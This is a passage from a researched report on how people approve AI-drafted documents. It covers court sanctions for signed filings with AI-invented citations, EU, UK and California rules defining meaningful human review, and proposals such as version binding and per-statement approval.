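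One decision can cover several statements when they raise the same question. If 20 of the 60 statements take their figures from the same government table, a reviewer can decide once whether the table is a suitable source, much as one consent under the GDPR can cover several operations with the same purpose. That decision doesn't settle whether the AI system copied each figure correctly, but software could check the figures against the table.

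The ministerial exception also has an equivalent for AI-generated work. In a code change, renaming a variable in 200 files is technical, but a single line that alters who can open customer records needs its own decision, even if the AI system wrote both. In a medical note, a drug's dose is a separate matter, but the layout is not. Apple's inconsistent account of its nominal-value change is a reason not to let someone in a hurry decide which parts are technical. A company could set those categories before anyone drafts the document.

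One approval can properly record a judgment about the whole. The same Apple ballot included one advisory vote on its top executives' pay, which consisted of salaries, bonuses and stock awards. Gralnick argued unsuccessfully that Apple had disclosed too little about this pay, but neither he nor Greenlight asked for a separate vote on each element. Whether the report answers the client's question is also a judgment about the whole.

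### Cookie banners and the cost of more clicks

The obvious objection to separate approvals is that people stop thinking about them. EU law generally requires websites to get consent for cookies that aren't strictly necessary, so visitors see one banner after another. Many presumably click whatever closes the banner fastest. A manager with 60 boxes to tick may be doing the same by the tenth. The log would then be more misleading than a single click, because 60 separate approvals look like careful work.

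The Planet49 case itself supports this objection. The lottery's first checkbox linked to a list of 57 companies, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. If someone didn't remove enough companies, Planet49 chose up to 30 on their behalf. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held in *Cookie-Einwilligung II* (2020) that this was not valid consent to advertising calls, because going through the list took far too long for someone who only wanted to enter a lottery, and people who gave up didn't know which companies they had agreed to hear from. The BGH objected to a design that seemed intended to make people give up, not just to the list's length.

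EU lawmakers are trying to reduce the number of cookie banners. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text that would exempt some cookies from consent, including ones that measure contextual advertising, and make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The text is a negotiating position and not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The dispute is good evidence that people find banners a nuisance, but it doesn't measure how often they click without reading.

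The best reply is that banners divide consent badly, because they put much the same question on every site to people who came for something else. The remedy is to ask fewer questions, and to ask separate ones only where a person might give different answers. Nineteen groups want the EU to make browser signals binding for each company and each purpose, as Rijo describes in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026). A person could then set a preference in the browser instead of answering every banner, and still accept one use of their data while refusing another.

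The manager's company could do the same by exempting the technical parts, grouping statements that depend on the same source, and having an analyst approve the individual facts. That might leave the manager with eight decisions about the conclusions. Only trials can show whether people would check more carefully if they approved items separately. But the company could also borrow the GDPR's rule that silence is not consent and leave out any statement nobody has approved, so that a manager who ran out of time would send the client a shorter report rather than an unchecked one.

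## Court rulings on signed filings that contained AI inventions

Lawyers usually sign a brief once, at the end, however many cases it cites. Like the manager's click, the signature approves everything at once. But under a rule in American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies having checked it, and judges can penalize a lawyer who hasn't. Since 2023, judges have applied that rule to filings that cite cases AI systems made up.

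### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party who doesn't have one, to sign every pleading and written motion. By presenting the document to the court, the signer certifies that, as far as they know after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious case for changing it. Good faith is no defense, because judges ask whether the inquiry was objectively reasonable.

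The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) relies on two Supreme Court decisions that explained a signer's duty long before AI drafting. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel (1989), the Court called the duty a "nondelegable responsibility" and held that judges could penalize only the lawyer who signed, not the law firm. A 1993 amendment exposed firms to penalties too, but signers kept their duty. In Business Guides v. Chromatic (1991), the Court held that a signer certifies having read the document, made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, and concluded that both support it.

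Signing a contract without reading it binds the signer, as it did Harriet L'Estrange, but a lawyer who signs a motion without reading it also makes a false statement to the court, because the signature certifies that the lawyer has read it.

Judges rarely have reason to check whether a lawyer read a motion before signing it unless something in the motion is wrong. Under the test the Wyoming court applied, a filing breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have shown that the law didn't support its arguments. A lawyer who signs a sound motion without reading it is therefore unlikely to face a penalty.

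### Wadsworth v. Walmart: three signatures and no checks

The Wyoming order came from a lawsuit that the Wadsworth family brought against Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. On January 22, 2025, the family's lawyers filed motions about what evidence the jury should hear. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

Rudwin Ayala drafted the motions and uploaded them to his firm's in-house AI tool with requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine". He had never used AI this way, and he kept the cases it supplied without looking them up. The motions had three lawyers' electronic signatures.

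| Lawyer | Role | Checks before filing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudwin Ayala | Drafted the motions | Did not verify the AI tool's citations | $3,000 fine and removal from the case |
| T. Michael Morgan | Supervised Ayala and suggested one topic for the motions | None; apparently never received a copy | $1,000 fine |
| Taly Goody | Local counsel, who had sponsored the other two so that they could appear in Wyoming | None; apparently never received a copy | $1,000 fine |

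Judge Kelly Rankin found it understandable that Morgan had relied on Ayala, an experienced colleague whose other filings in the case appear to cite real cases. But Morgan and Goody had made no inquiry at all, and the judge held that this was unreasonable no matter how good their colleague was. He compared them to people who sign contracts without reading them, although failing to read is misconduct only under Rule 11.

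The judge added that it would have been a "closer call" if either of them had made some inquiry. A supervisor might therefore be able to rely on a colleague after asking how they checked the citations and getting a convincing answer.

Even a quick look might have exposed the invented cases. Their citations had no page references and lacked the full dates that the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis supply when a lawyer copies a citation. The motions carried three certifications of reading and inquiry, but nobody had looked up any of the invented cases.

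### Relying on someone else's research

A signer who reads a filing without checking its sources can still miss invented ones. In Rangel, a ruling from the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2025), a lawyer with no experience of appeals hired a freelance paralegal to help draft a brief. The lawyer read and finalized the draft, then filed it with nonexistent authorities and made-up quotations still in it. The court referred him to the Florida Bar.

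In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English court took a similar view of relying on other people's research. Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the judgment of the court, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources such as the official law reports. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they do when they rely on a trainee's work.

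In the first case, a man sought temporary housing from a London council. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had signed a document setting out his case. It cited five cases that do not exist and wrongly described the council as required to house him, when under the statute it only "may". Forey denied using AI, and the court never established where the cases came from. The charity that had hired her, Haringey Law Centre, did not normally check barristers' citations.

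When the council's solicitor reported that he couldn't find the cases, Forey drafted a reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors" and asked the law centre to review it. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, told a paralegal to send it with only the pronouns changed, from "me" and "I" to "we".

A judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp's court referred Forey and Amadigwe to their regulators. It found grounds to start contempt proceedings against Forey but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and there were doubts about her supervision. It cleared the paralegal, who had followed instructions throughout.

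The second case was a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and a related company. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had done legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, submitted it to the court without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

According to Hussain's lawyer, a barrister had also seen the documents and advised against making the application, but hadn't pointed out that any citations were fake. The exact advice is in dispute. If the lawyer's account is right, it counts against the argument that the manager should judge the report as a whole, because an expert gave sound advice on the overall case without mentioning the false citations.

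Sharp didn't think more written guidance would be enough. She called on the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had done so. This puts some of the responsibility on the people who control training, supervision and workloads, in line with Elish's account of the moral crumple zone.

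### Fletcher v. Experian: real cases with invented quotations

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc.* (2026) is a leading American appeals ruling on the subject. It came from the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Heather Hersh was the only lawyer to sign a brief containing 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Nearly all the quotations were attributed to real cases, so someone who checked only that each case existed would have missed them. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod observed that AI errors now often take the form of fake quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

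The court asked Hersh how she had verified the brief. She blamed summaries in public legal databases, so the judges searched the summaries of every case she cited and found none of the problem passages. She did not describe any steps she had taken to verify her factual claims, even when the judges asked directly, and they concluded she had taken none. They fined her $2,500 and noted that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

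The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. It dropped the idea after several people commented that existing rules already required accurate filings. The Supreme Court of Florida, by contrast, added a requirement in *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since that decision in May 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's courts also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

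Florida's wording is better evidence of what the signer was supposed to do, because a lawyer could perhaps dispute what counts as a reasonable inquiry but not whether a case exists. Florida judges have also adopted the Fifth Circuit's view that lawyers can no longer claim ignorance of the risks, as in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026).

### JMOR Properties: the checked draft and the filed draft

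In August 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal considered the conduct of Barry Leff, a lawyer who had filed a petition full of false citations, in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026). Leff said he normally has AI software research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He told the court that he had done this here and removed all the fabrications, but that he then opened the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's original draft.

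The judges referred him to the Florida Bar without deciding whether the story was true. Even if it was, he had not verified the citations in the document he signed and filed.

The same thing could happen to the manager without anyone being obviously at fault. Suppose an analyst checks all 60 statements in the report on Tuesday. On Wednesday a colleague asks the AI system to shorten the report, and on Thursday the manager approves the shorter version for the client, believing that the analyst has checked it. The analyst checked only the longer version.

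Version binding prevents this by tying an approval to one version, so that any later change requires a new approval. Software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different code. The system stores the code when the analyst approves the file, recalculates it when someone tries to send the file, and blocks the file if the codes differ. Leff promised the court that he would confirm he had the correct draft before filing. That check depends on his attention, which had apparently lapsed before, whereas version binding would have blocked the AI's draft because no recorded approval matched it.

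Leff gave the court the version of the petition he said he had meant to file, and the judges found that it left out the law that decided the matter. Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they could not hear this kind of petition. Verifying every citation in a document doesn't reveal a relevant case that was left out, and with version binding the court would still have received this incomplete petition.

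### Judges who withdrew their own orders

Two federal judges had given a similar explanation for errors of their own in 2025. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals's chambers in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case involving CorMedix. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate's chambers in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order in a lawsuit by the Jackson Federation of Teachers. Lawyers in both cases pointed out errors, and the judges withdrew the documents.

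Senator Charles Grassley then asked the judges about AI. Grassley (2025) listed the reported errors in Wingate's order, which named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case. Neals's opinion attributed fake quotes to the defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

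Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their draft opinions normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking tools, but that an early draft had gone out without this review. Both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Wingate called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it became public.

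Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened his review policy. These changes should improve the drafts that go through review, but both judges attributed the errors to the release of a draft that had skipped review. Neither described a control that would stop staff from releasing another unreviewed draft.

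Leff gave a similar excuse and was referred to the bar, while the judges had to answer a senator's questions. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, so it can't be used to penalize a judge for signing an unchecked order.

### What the count of known cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of legal decisions about AI-generated errors. It held 149 cases in early June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 1,545 a year later, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By October 10, 2026, the total had grown by another 639 cases, about five a day, to 2,184.

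Many of these cases involve people representing themselves, so no lawyer signed the filing. They accounted for 30 of the 50 entries that Charlotin dated between January 13 and 26, 2026. Of the rest, 18 involved lawyers, one a prosecutor and one a judge. In February 2026, Elrod put the database's count for lawyers in the United States at 239.

The database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, so it leaves out mere allegations and errors that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, what share of those still contain inventions when filed, or how often someone notices. The chance that a judge then writes about the inventions and Charlotin hears of the decision is no easier to estimate. If one in ten flawed filings ended up in the database, the 2,184 known cases would imply about 22,000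 flawed filings in total.

The growth in D therefore doesn't show that lawyers are checking less. N has surely risen, and d probably has too, because opponents now know what to look for and can use automated checkers, including one that Charlotin built. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain inventions could have fallen while the list grew more than tenfold.

No database records the successful checks either, because a lawyer who finds an invented case before filing deletes it. To learn how often signing leads to a real check, a researcher would need a sample of signed filings and records of what the signers did before they signed.

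### Whether penalties make signers check

The rulings are good evidence that a signature lets a court assign blame. They are much weaker evidence that it leads to review.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in two lawyers' briefs, though it made no finding that they had used AI. The court fined the lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees and double costs. Judge John Bush concluded that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate", because similar cases kept arriving. He may be right, but a steady number of cases doesn't prove it unless the number of AI-assisted filings is also steady.

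A direct warning from a judge can fail to keep AI errors out of later filings. In June 2025, a judge in Texas found that Hersh had acted recklessly in a different case but did not fine her, and she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candor. Within months, she filed the brief with the 16 fabricated quotations. In Lacey v. State Farm, another 2025 case that Sharp described, a judge told lawyers about two false citations in their brief. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. These are among the worst cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical lawyer.

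Ayala's case suggests that the size of the fine may not be the main problem. Suppose checking a citation takes a lawyer ten minutes and costs about $67 at $400 an hour. Opponents can easily find invented cases, and Walmart's side raised the possibility of AI use within a week. If a false citation is certain to be caught, a $3,000 fine alone makes checking worthwhile whenever the chance that the citation is false exceeds about 2 percent. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent, though newer tools may do better. Checking would have been worth the time, so Ayala presumably trusted the tool or didn't think about the risk, and a larger fine has little effect on someone who thinks nothing is wrong.

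Junior staff can also take the blame. In one case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a lawyer whose client's motion contained false citations admitted her "wrongful reliance" and fired her firm's junior attorney. The firing doesn't give the next junior attorney more time to check citations, though it may have been justified.

Penalties and public embarrassment have led some organizations to change their procedures. Haringey Law Centre now tells its staff to check every barrister's citations, and Wingate's chambers now print the cases. Ayala's firm, Morgan & Morgan, had already trained staff not to use its AI tool as he did. Afterward it added another click, with which users acknowledge that they must independently verify the tool's output. Nobody has published data on whether any of the new procedures catch errors.

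Lawyers' errors are also more likely to be caught than the manager's. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation, and judges have staff who can do the same, while the manager's client may trust the report without checking it. If the threat of exposure doesn't reliably make lawyers check their filings, it is probably even less likely to make the manager check the report.

Some judges have started asking for proof that filers checked their citations. In January 2026, a federal court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every filing confirming that the lawyer had personally checked all citations and quotations. This statement is more specific than an ordinary signature but no harder to give falsely. The same month, a court in Montana required a man without a lawyer to file a paper copy of every authority he cited, which is harder to do if a case doesn't exist.

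The copies must come from a trustworthy source, however. In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the judge ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited, and the lawyer had ChatGPT generate excerpts of them. The Sixth Circuit asked the lawyers in Whiting for copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis with every quoted passage highlighted. They refused and called the order void. If they had complied, the judges could have checked which cases and quotations were real without relying on the lawyers' word. The manager's company could also ask for a copy of each cited study with the supporting passage marked. A statement with no study behind it would then have no copy attached.

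## How regulators define real human review

Courts usually decide whether a signer checked enough only after someone finds an error. Some regulators and legislatures have tried to define proper human review in advance, because their rules treat reviewed work differently. The European Union has the most detailed definition for AI-written text, since a publisher there can omit an AI label if a human reviewed the text first.

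### The EU's labeling rule

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires organizations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers some law enforcement uses. The article also covers deep fakes.

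The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* of July 20, 2026, explain these terms. They aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it, whether or not they pay. The rule covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and AI-altered investor reports on a listed company's website. It doesn't cover internal documents, private correspondence, or a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations.

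The rule usually wouldn't cover the manager's report while only the client has it. It could cover a similar report in the EU if the client posted it online, as the Australian department did with Deloitte's. The duty would presumably fall on the manager's company, because the guidelines don't place it on a client that commissions work without deciding how the supplier uses AI.

Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two limits. The label can also hurt publishers, since readers in the experiments Naito cites rated text with an AI label as less accurate. Publishers therefore have a good reason to claim that a human reviewed the text.

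### What the reviewer has to do

Paragraph 134 of the guidelines defines human review as the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, as in academic peer review. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually exercises authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its information and the trustworthiness of its sources.

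A publisher needs only human review or editorial control, not both. The definition of human review depends on knowledge of the subject and that of editorial control on the power to stop publication, and neither mentions the other requirement. A toxicologist who finds an error in an article on food additives but can't get anyone to correct it has arguably reviewed the article, but the review isn't substantive because the error still reaches the reader.

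Paragraph 135 excludes spell-checking, grammatical correction, automated review and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" from human review. Having an editorial policy isn't enough either. A manager who approved a 40-page report after four minutes would almost certainly fail this test, whatever the approval log showed.

The European Commission gives examples of text that qualifies for the exception:

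- a newspaper article or summary under the control of the editor-in-chief
- an academic blog that has gone through internal peer review
- a sustainability report on a listed company's website, reviewed by professionals in relevant functions such as compliance
- a public safety warning that a public official approved before it went out
- an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, if a human has reviewed the translation

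Three other examples do not count as real human review. The first is a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without any deliberate human review. The second is a set of AI-generated articles that another AI system reviews and edits before a human editor checks the grammar. The third is a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

The safety warning example is somewhat at odds with the exclusion of cursory approval, because it mentions an official approving the warning but not anyone examining it. However, a flood warning may be only three sentences long, so an official who knows the situation can check all of it while reading it. Reading through a sustainability report with hundreds of figures isn't enough to check them all.

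None of the failing examples involves a serious but incomplete review. Suppose an expert reads a whole report before publication but checks only five of its 60 AI-written statements. That is more than a cursory approval, and it includes some fact-checking, but the guidelines don't specify how much a reviewer must check. An authority could read "fact-checking the accuracy of the content" as covering every factual statement. A publisher could reply that the guidelines allow it to rely on professional standards where relevant, and that editors have never rechecked every fact in a story. Until a court or authority decides such a case, publishers won't know how many statements a reviewer can leave unchecked.

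Under paragraph 136, if an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after editorial sign-off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated. Any "substantive AI intervention" at that stage voids the exception. If AI shortened a report after an analyst had checked it, the report would presumably need a second review to qualify for the exception again.

An AI tool that only corrects commas after the sign-off probably doesn't void the approval. But shortening "may reduce readmissions in some hospitals" to "reduces readmissions" removes only four words and turns a tentative claim about some hospitals into a definite, general one. Version binding would show that the file had changed but not whether the change was substantive, so someone has to compare the two versions.

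### A review policy without a record of each review

Publishers can show that they comply by using a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, which sets out commitments for signatories. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), on July 8, 2026, four weeks after the Code came out, the Commission concluded that it adequately covers the obligations.

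Under Commitment 4, media companies already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must name who holds editorial responsibility and describe the organizational measures and staff that make adequate review possible. However, signatories don't have to "document individual instances of human review".

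The first draft of the Code, available as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), would have required publishers to keep the date of the review and approval, along with a file name, web address or other reference to the final approved version. The second draft dropped these requirements in March 2026, as Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes, and the final Code didn't restore them.

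This makes the exception hard to verify, because readers can't tell whether an unlabeled article contains no AI text, AI text that an expert checked, or AI text that nobody checked. If someone complains to the authority about a false statistic in one of these articles, the publisher can produce its policy, the name of the responsible editor and a description of the review team. Those documents are evidence that the publisher has a review process, but they don't establish that anyone applied it to this article or to the version that was published.

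The Code and the guidelines are also in tension. Under the guidelines, an editorial policy alone isn't review. Yet the guidelines direct authorities, when assessing signatories, to focus on whether the signatories have followed the Code, and the Code's main requirement here is a policy. Publishers that haven't signed can expect more requests for information. Signing isn't a safe harbor, as Faegre Drinker (2026) points out. Authorities can still investigate what a signatory does, but they may find few records about any particular article. The CJEU was stricter about proof of consent in *Orange România*.

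The lost records, a date and a file name, would have solved only part of the problem. They would have helped an authority detect an AI change made after approval, because the published text would differ from the approved file. But they would have logged only approvals of whole documents, and a manager who read nothing could have generated both with one click. The records would have been easy to keep, since document systems store dates and versions automatically, though a small publisher may not have such a system. Press organizations also have reason to worry about an authority inspecting their editing records. The Code allows signatories to record more about the review.

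An authority can still use the staffing description to detect a review process that couldn't work as described. Suppose a website publishes 180 AI-drafted articles a day, and its policy lists two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on them. That averages four minutes per article. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewers can properly check at most 36 of the 180. This calculation applies Naito's inequality to a publisher. It doesn't show which articles were properly checked, or whether any were.

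### Labeling only the AI's part

The Code also allows a signatory, where appropriate, to label only the part of a text that is AI-generated or AI-altered. A newspaper could label an AI-written summary and leave the reporter's article below it unlabeled. This gives publishers an alternative to treating one approval as a review of the whole document.

For example, if experts had checked 45 of the 60 AI-written statements in a published report before the deadline, the publisher could label only the other 15. Neither the Code nor the guidelines state that the review exception applies to each statement separately, but that seems a reasonable way to combine them. A careful check of the conclusions would then not count as review of an appendix that nobody had read.

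Readers would still learn less from the label than they might think. Bontcheva and colleagues note that the disclosure is meant to inform people about AI's role in the content, not about whether the content is trustworthy. The EU's optional icons include versions marked "generated" and "modified", but none for "unchecked". A reader who saw labels on 15 statements would learn that AI wrote them, but might wrongly conclude that humans wrote the other 45.

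### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR has relied on a similar distinction for longer. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorized by law, and explicit consent. A company can avoid Article 22 by involving a human, so regulators had to decide how much involvement is enough. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities ruled out token involvement. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

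The CJEU addressed the human's role in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, although on an ordinary reading only the lender had made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

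By analogy, a human's approval may add little human judgment if it depends almost entirely on an AI draft. But an auditor can't tell this from a high approval rate alone. If an AI system gets 98 percent of its statements right, a careful reviewer may approve 98 percent of them, and a careless reviewer who approves everything will have almost the same rate. The auditor would need to look at how the reviewer handled the 2 percent that were wrong.

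In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had examined the cases, which a lower court had accepted. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. A company in the manager's position could easily have the same difficulty proving that its review was meaningful if its log contained only a name and a time.

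### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Since February 5, 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to a Chambers article on AI in recruitment, the involvement must be active and genuine, and a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Letting rejected applicants appeal to a human afterward therefore doesn't meet the test for the original rejection.

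The new law also often lets an organization make decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them contest it. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change could make organizations more honest, since they have less to gain by pretending that a human decided. It also means that fewer decisions need human involvement when they are first made.

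The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its interpretation of meaningful human involvement in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A&O Shearman report that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools, without effective human oversight. An ICO impact assessment (2026) also refers to "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful human involvement. The sample of employers is too small to establish how common the problem is. It does show that a legal definition of human involvement, in force in some form since 2018, hasn't been enough to produce it reliably.

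### Article 14: people who can intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It would rarely apply to software that drafts a manager's report. It doesn't apply to anyone yet, and a 2026 amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

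The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These powers are useful, but the general rule doesn't require anyone to examine a particular output. For example, someone overseeing a credit-scoring system could have the power to stop it and reject its scores, yet never examine a score.

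Under the EU AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, an organization can't act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. EU or national law may waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum work where that check would be disproportionate. The rule applies to each match, so one approval of a day's results wouldn't be enough. Lawmakers were evidently able to require part-by-part review where a single mistake could lead to someone's arrest or exclusion.

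Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider can display a warning about overreliance, but the employer decides whether an overseer has 20 or 300 cases to review that day. The technical standards that should add detail are also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

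### California's rule for police reports

California's SB 524, enacted in October 2025, is a narrower law on signed AI drafts. It covers software that writes police reports from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings or an officer's dictation. These reports can shape a prosecution from the start. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned that police narratives too often "become the default truth", according to a California State Senate press release.

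*California SB 524* (full text in AGORA) requires agencies to have a policy under which each AI-assisted report names the AI program and states that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts in it "are true and correct". One signature still covers the whole report, but the requirement is demanding because it applies to every fact and the signer usually witnessed some of the events.

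The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. An audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio used to create the draft. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, so the officer adopts the account only by signing the final version.

The EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, values the first draft because judges, defense lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report to see which portions the officer wrote. Before the law passed, the EFF had criticized report-writing software as designed to hide this information. For example, a draft might describe a suspect as "reaching for his waistband", and the final report might keep those words even though the video shows him raising his hands. A defense lawyer could use the draft to show that the software wrote the false description and the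 officer signed it unchanged.

The presence or absence of edits doesn't prove how carefully an officer reviewed a draft. An accurate draft may need no corrections, and an officer might fix a street name but overlook the detail about the waistband. The recordings are more useful because someone else can check the facts against them, but the law doesn't require a record of whether the officer watched them before signing.

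An EU publisher may drop the AI label once a human has reviewed the text, but a California officer must both review the report and disclose that AI was used. If the officer's review was poor, readers of the report still know that AI was involved and can ask for the draft, a warning that readers of an unlabeled EU article don't get.

### How the tests compare

| Test | Who must review | What they must examine | Power they need | Record that remains |
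|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(4), with guidelines and Code | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | The substance, including facts | An editor must be able to change or reject the text; not specified for other reviewers | A policy and the name of whoever is responsible, but no record of each review |
| EU Article 14 | Competent, trained overseers | The system's operation; each match in biometric identification | To disregard or reverse output and stop the system | System logs, with the verifiers' identities for biometric matches |
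| GDPR Article 22 | Someone competent to judge the decision | All relevant data | To change the decision | No set form, but the company may have to prove the involvement |
| UK test | Someone actively and genuinely involved | The decision, before it takes effect | To change the outcome | No set form |
| California SB 524 | The officer who prepared the report | The whole report, including its facts | Not specified | Signature, first AI draft, user's identity and any source recordings |

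The tests largely agree that a proper reviewer must engage with the content or decision, and most also require that the reviewer be able to change it. They differ most in the records they leave. California's test leaves the best records for checking a signed document afterward, but its law covers only one kind of document. The EU's guidelines describe review in the most detail, but the Code requires almost no evidence that a particular review took place.

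### Whether such rules legitimize nominal oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. People often defer to algorithms, and when they override one, they frequently make the result worse. Requiring human oversight can therefore reassure the public and make a faulty system seem acceptable without making it safer. It also shifts blame from the agencies and vendors who chose the system to the employee who operates it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

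In Green's view, requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this, because the requirement doesn't give people abilities they lack. Rules that apply only to solely automated decisions worsen the problem by encouraging organizations to add a superficial human step. The Uber case and the ICO's findings on recruitment both fit that concern.

Uber drivers could challenge their deactivation under Article 22 arguably because the law distinguishes real involvement from symbolic involvement. Without that distinction, Uber's claim that employees had looked at the cases might have been enough to defeat the challenge. Paragraph 135 of the Commission's guidelines similarly rules out cursory approval, so a publisher can't easily claim to have misunderstood. But these definitions help only if someone investigates and the evidence still exists. The drivers knew they had lost their accounts and had a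 reason to sue, but a reader misled by an unlabeled article may never find out.

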